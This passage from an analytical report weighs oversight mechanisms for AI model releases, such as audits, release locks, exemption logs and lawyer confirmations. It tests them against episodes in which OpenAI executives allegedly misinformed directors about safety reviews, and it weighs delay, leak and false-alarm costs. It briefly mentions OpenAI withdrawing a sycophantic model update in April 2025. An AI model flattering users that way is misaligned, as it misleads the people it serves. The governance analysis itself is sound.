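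| Design | Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India | Claim that three GPT-4 enhancements had approval | Claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Probably only afterwards, and only with access to Microsoft's records | Yes, from the release board's documents | Perhaps, but probably later than Murati's own check |
| Launch list compared with approvals | Only if it included Microsoft's tests | Yes | Yes, if the approval was still missing near launch |
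| Release lock | Only if it covered Microsoft's systems | It would have blocked unapproved releases but not corrected the claim | Yes, unless someone entered a false exemption |
| Exemption log | Unlikely, since no exemption is known | No, because the claim was that approval existed | Yes, if directors checked the entry with the lawyer |
| Lawyer's written confirmation | No | No | Yes |
| Committee's own staff | Perhaps | Yes, if they asked for the documents | Perhaps |
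| Private meetings with protected safety leads | Perhaps, since an employee knew | Perhaps, if a lead knew what Altman had told directors | Yes, if Murati had been included and chose to raise it |
| Embedded evaluators on the November 2026 terms | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The test in India is the hardest to catch because a partner company, Microsoft, ran it. In addition to its own lists and locks, OpenAI would have needed its contract to require Microsoft to report each test and keep the model locked until the joint board approved the test.

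The GPT-4 enhancements are the easiest case. One written record contradicted the claim, so almost any arrangement that showed directors this record would have worked, even without a new right to delay releases.

These results overstate how well some of the designs would work. A rule about lawyers' advice naturally does well when tested against the episode that inspired it, but a future executive is unlikely to repeat the same mistake. Internal audit and routine comparison of records are more likely to work in other cases, because they do not depend on how an executive explains a missing review.

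### Delay, leaks and false alarms

A lock causes delay even when nobody misbehaves. If a company makes 50 releases a year and each approval takes two days, it loses 100 days if all other work must wait, but it may lose almost none if engineers can finish other tasks during the review. The lock should not apply when a company withdraws a model. When OpenAI decided to remove its sycophantic update in April 2025, waiting for approval would only have prolonged the harm.

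More people would also know about unreleased products. AI companies already worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Directors pose a similar problem, because some OpenAI directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI. The committee's own staff could compare the lists and tell directors only about mismatches, so directors wouldn't see most launch plans.

Comparing records will produce false alarms, because people mistype model names and forget to upload forms. If 3% of 200 releases and updates a year had such an error, there would be six false alarms. Staff could resolve most of them by asking for a document. An accusation that an executive lied is much harder to resolve, so it makes sense to check records before relying on testimony. The committee should still record how each mismatch arose, because someone could easily pass off a real bypass as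 a clerical error.

Some people would reject locks on principle because they want one accountable executive to decide. This is a reasonable objection to a lock that only the release board can open, but a much weaker one to lists, logs and audits, which leave the decision with the executive and only make it visible.

A lock can also leave the chief executive's authority intact. If the company's rules let him overrule the release board, he could have his own key. To use it, he would enter his name and reason, and the system would immediately send both to the directors, along with the reviewers' advice. He could still release the model that day, but not without the directors knowing. If the directors wanted the power to block a release beforehand, they would have to set a waiting period, perhaps 48 hours, which would sometimes delay a safe release.
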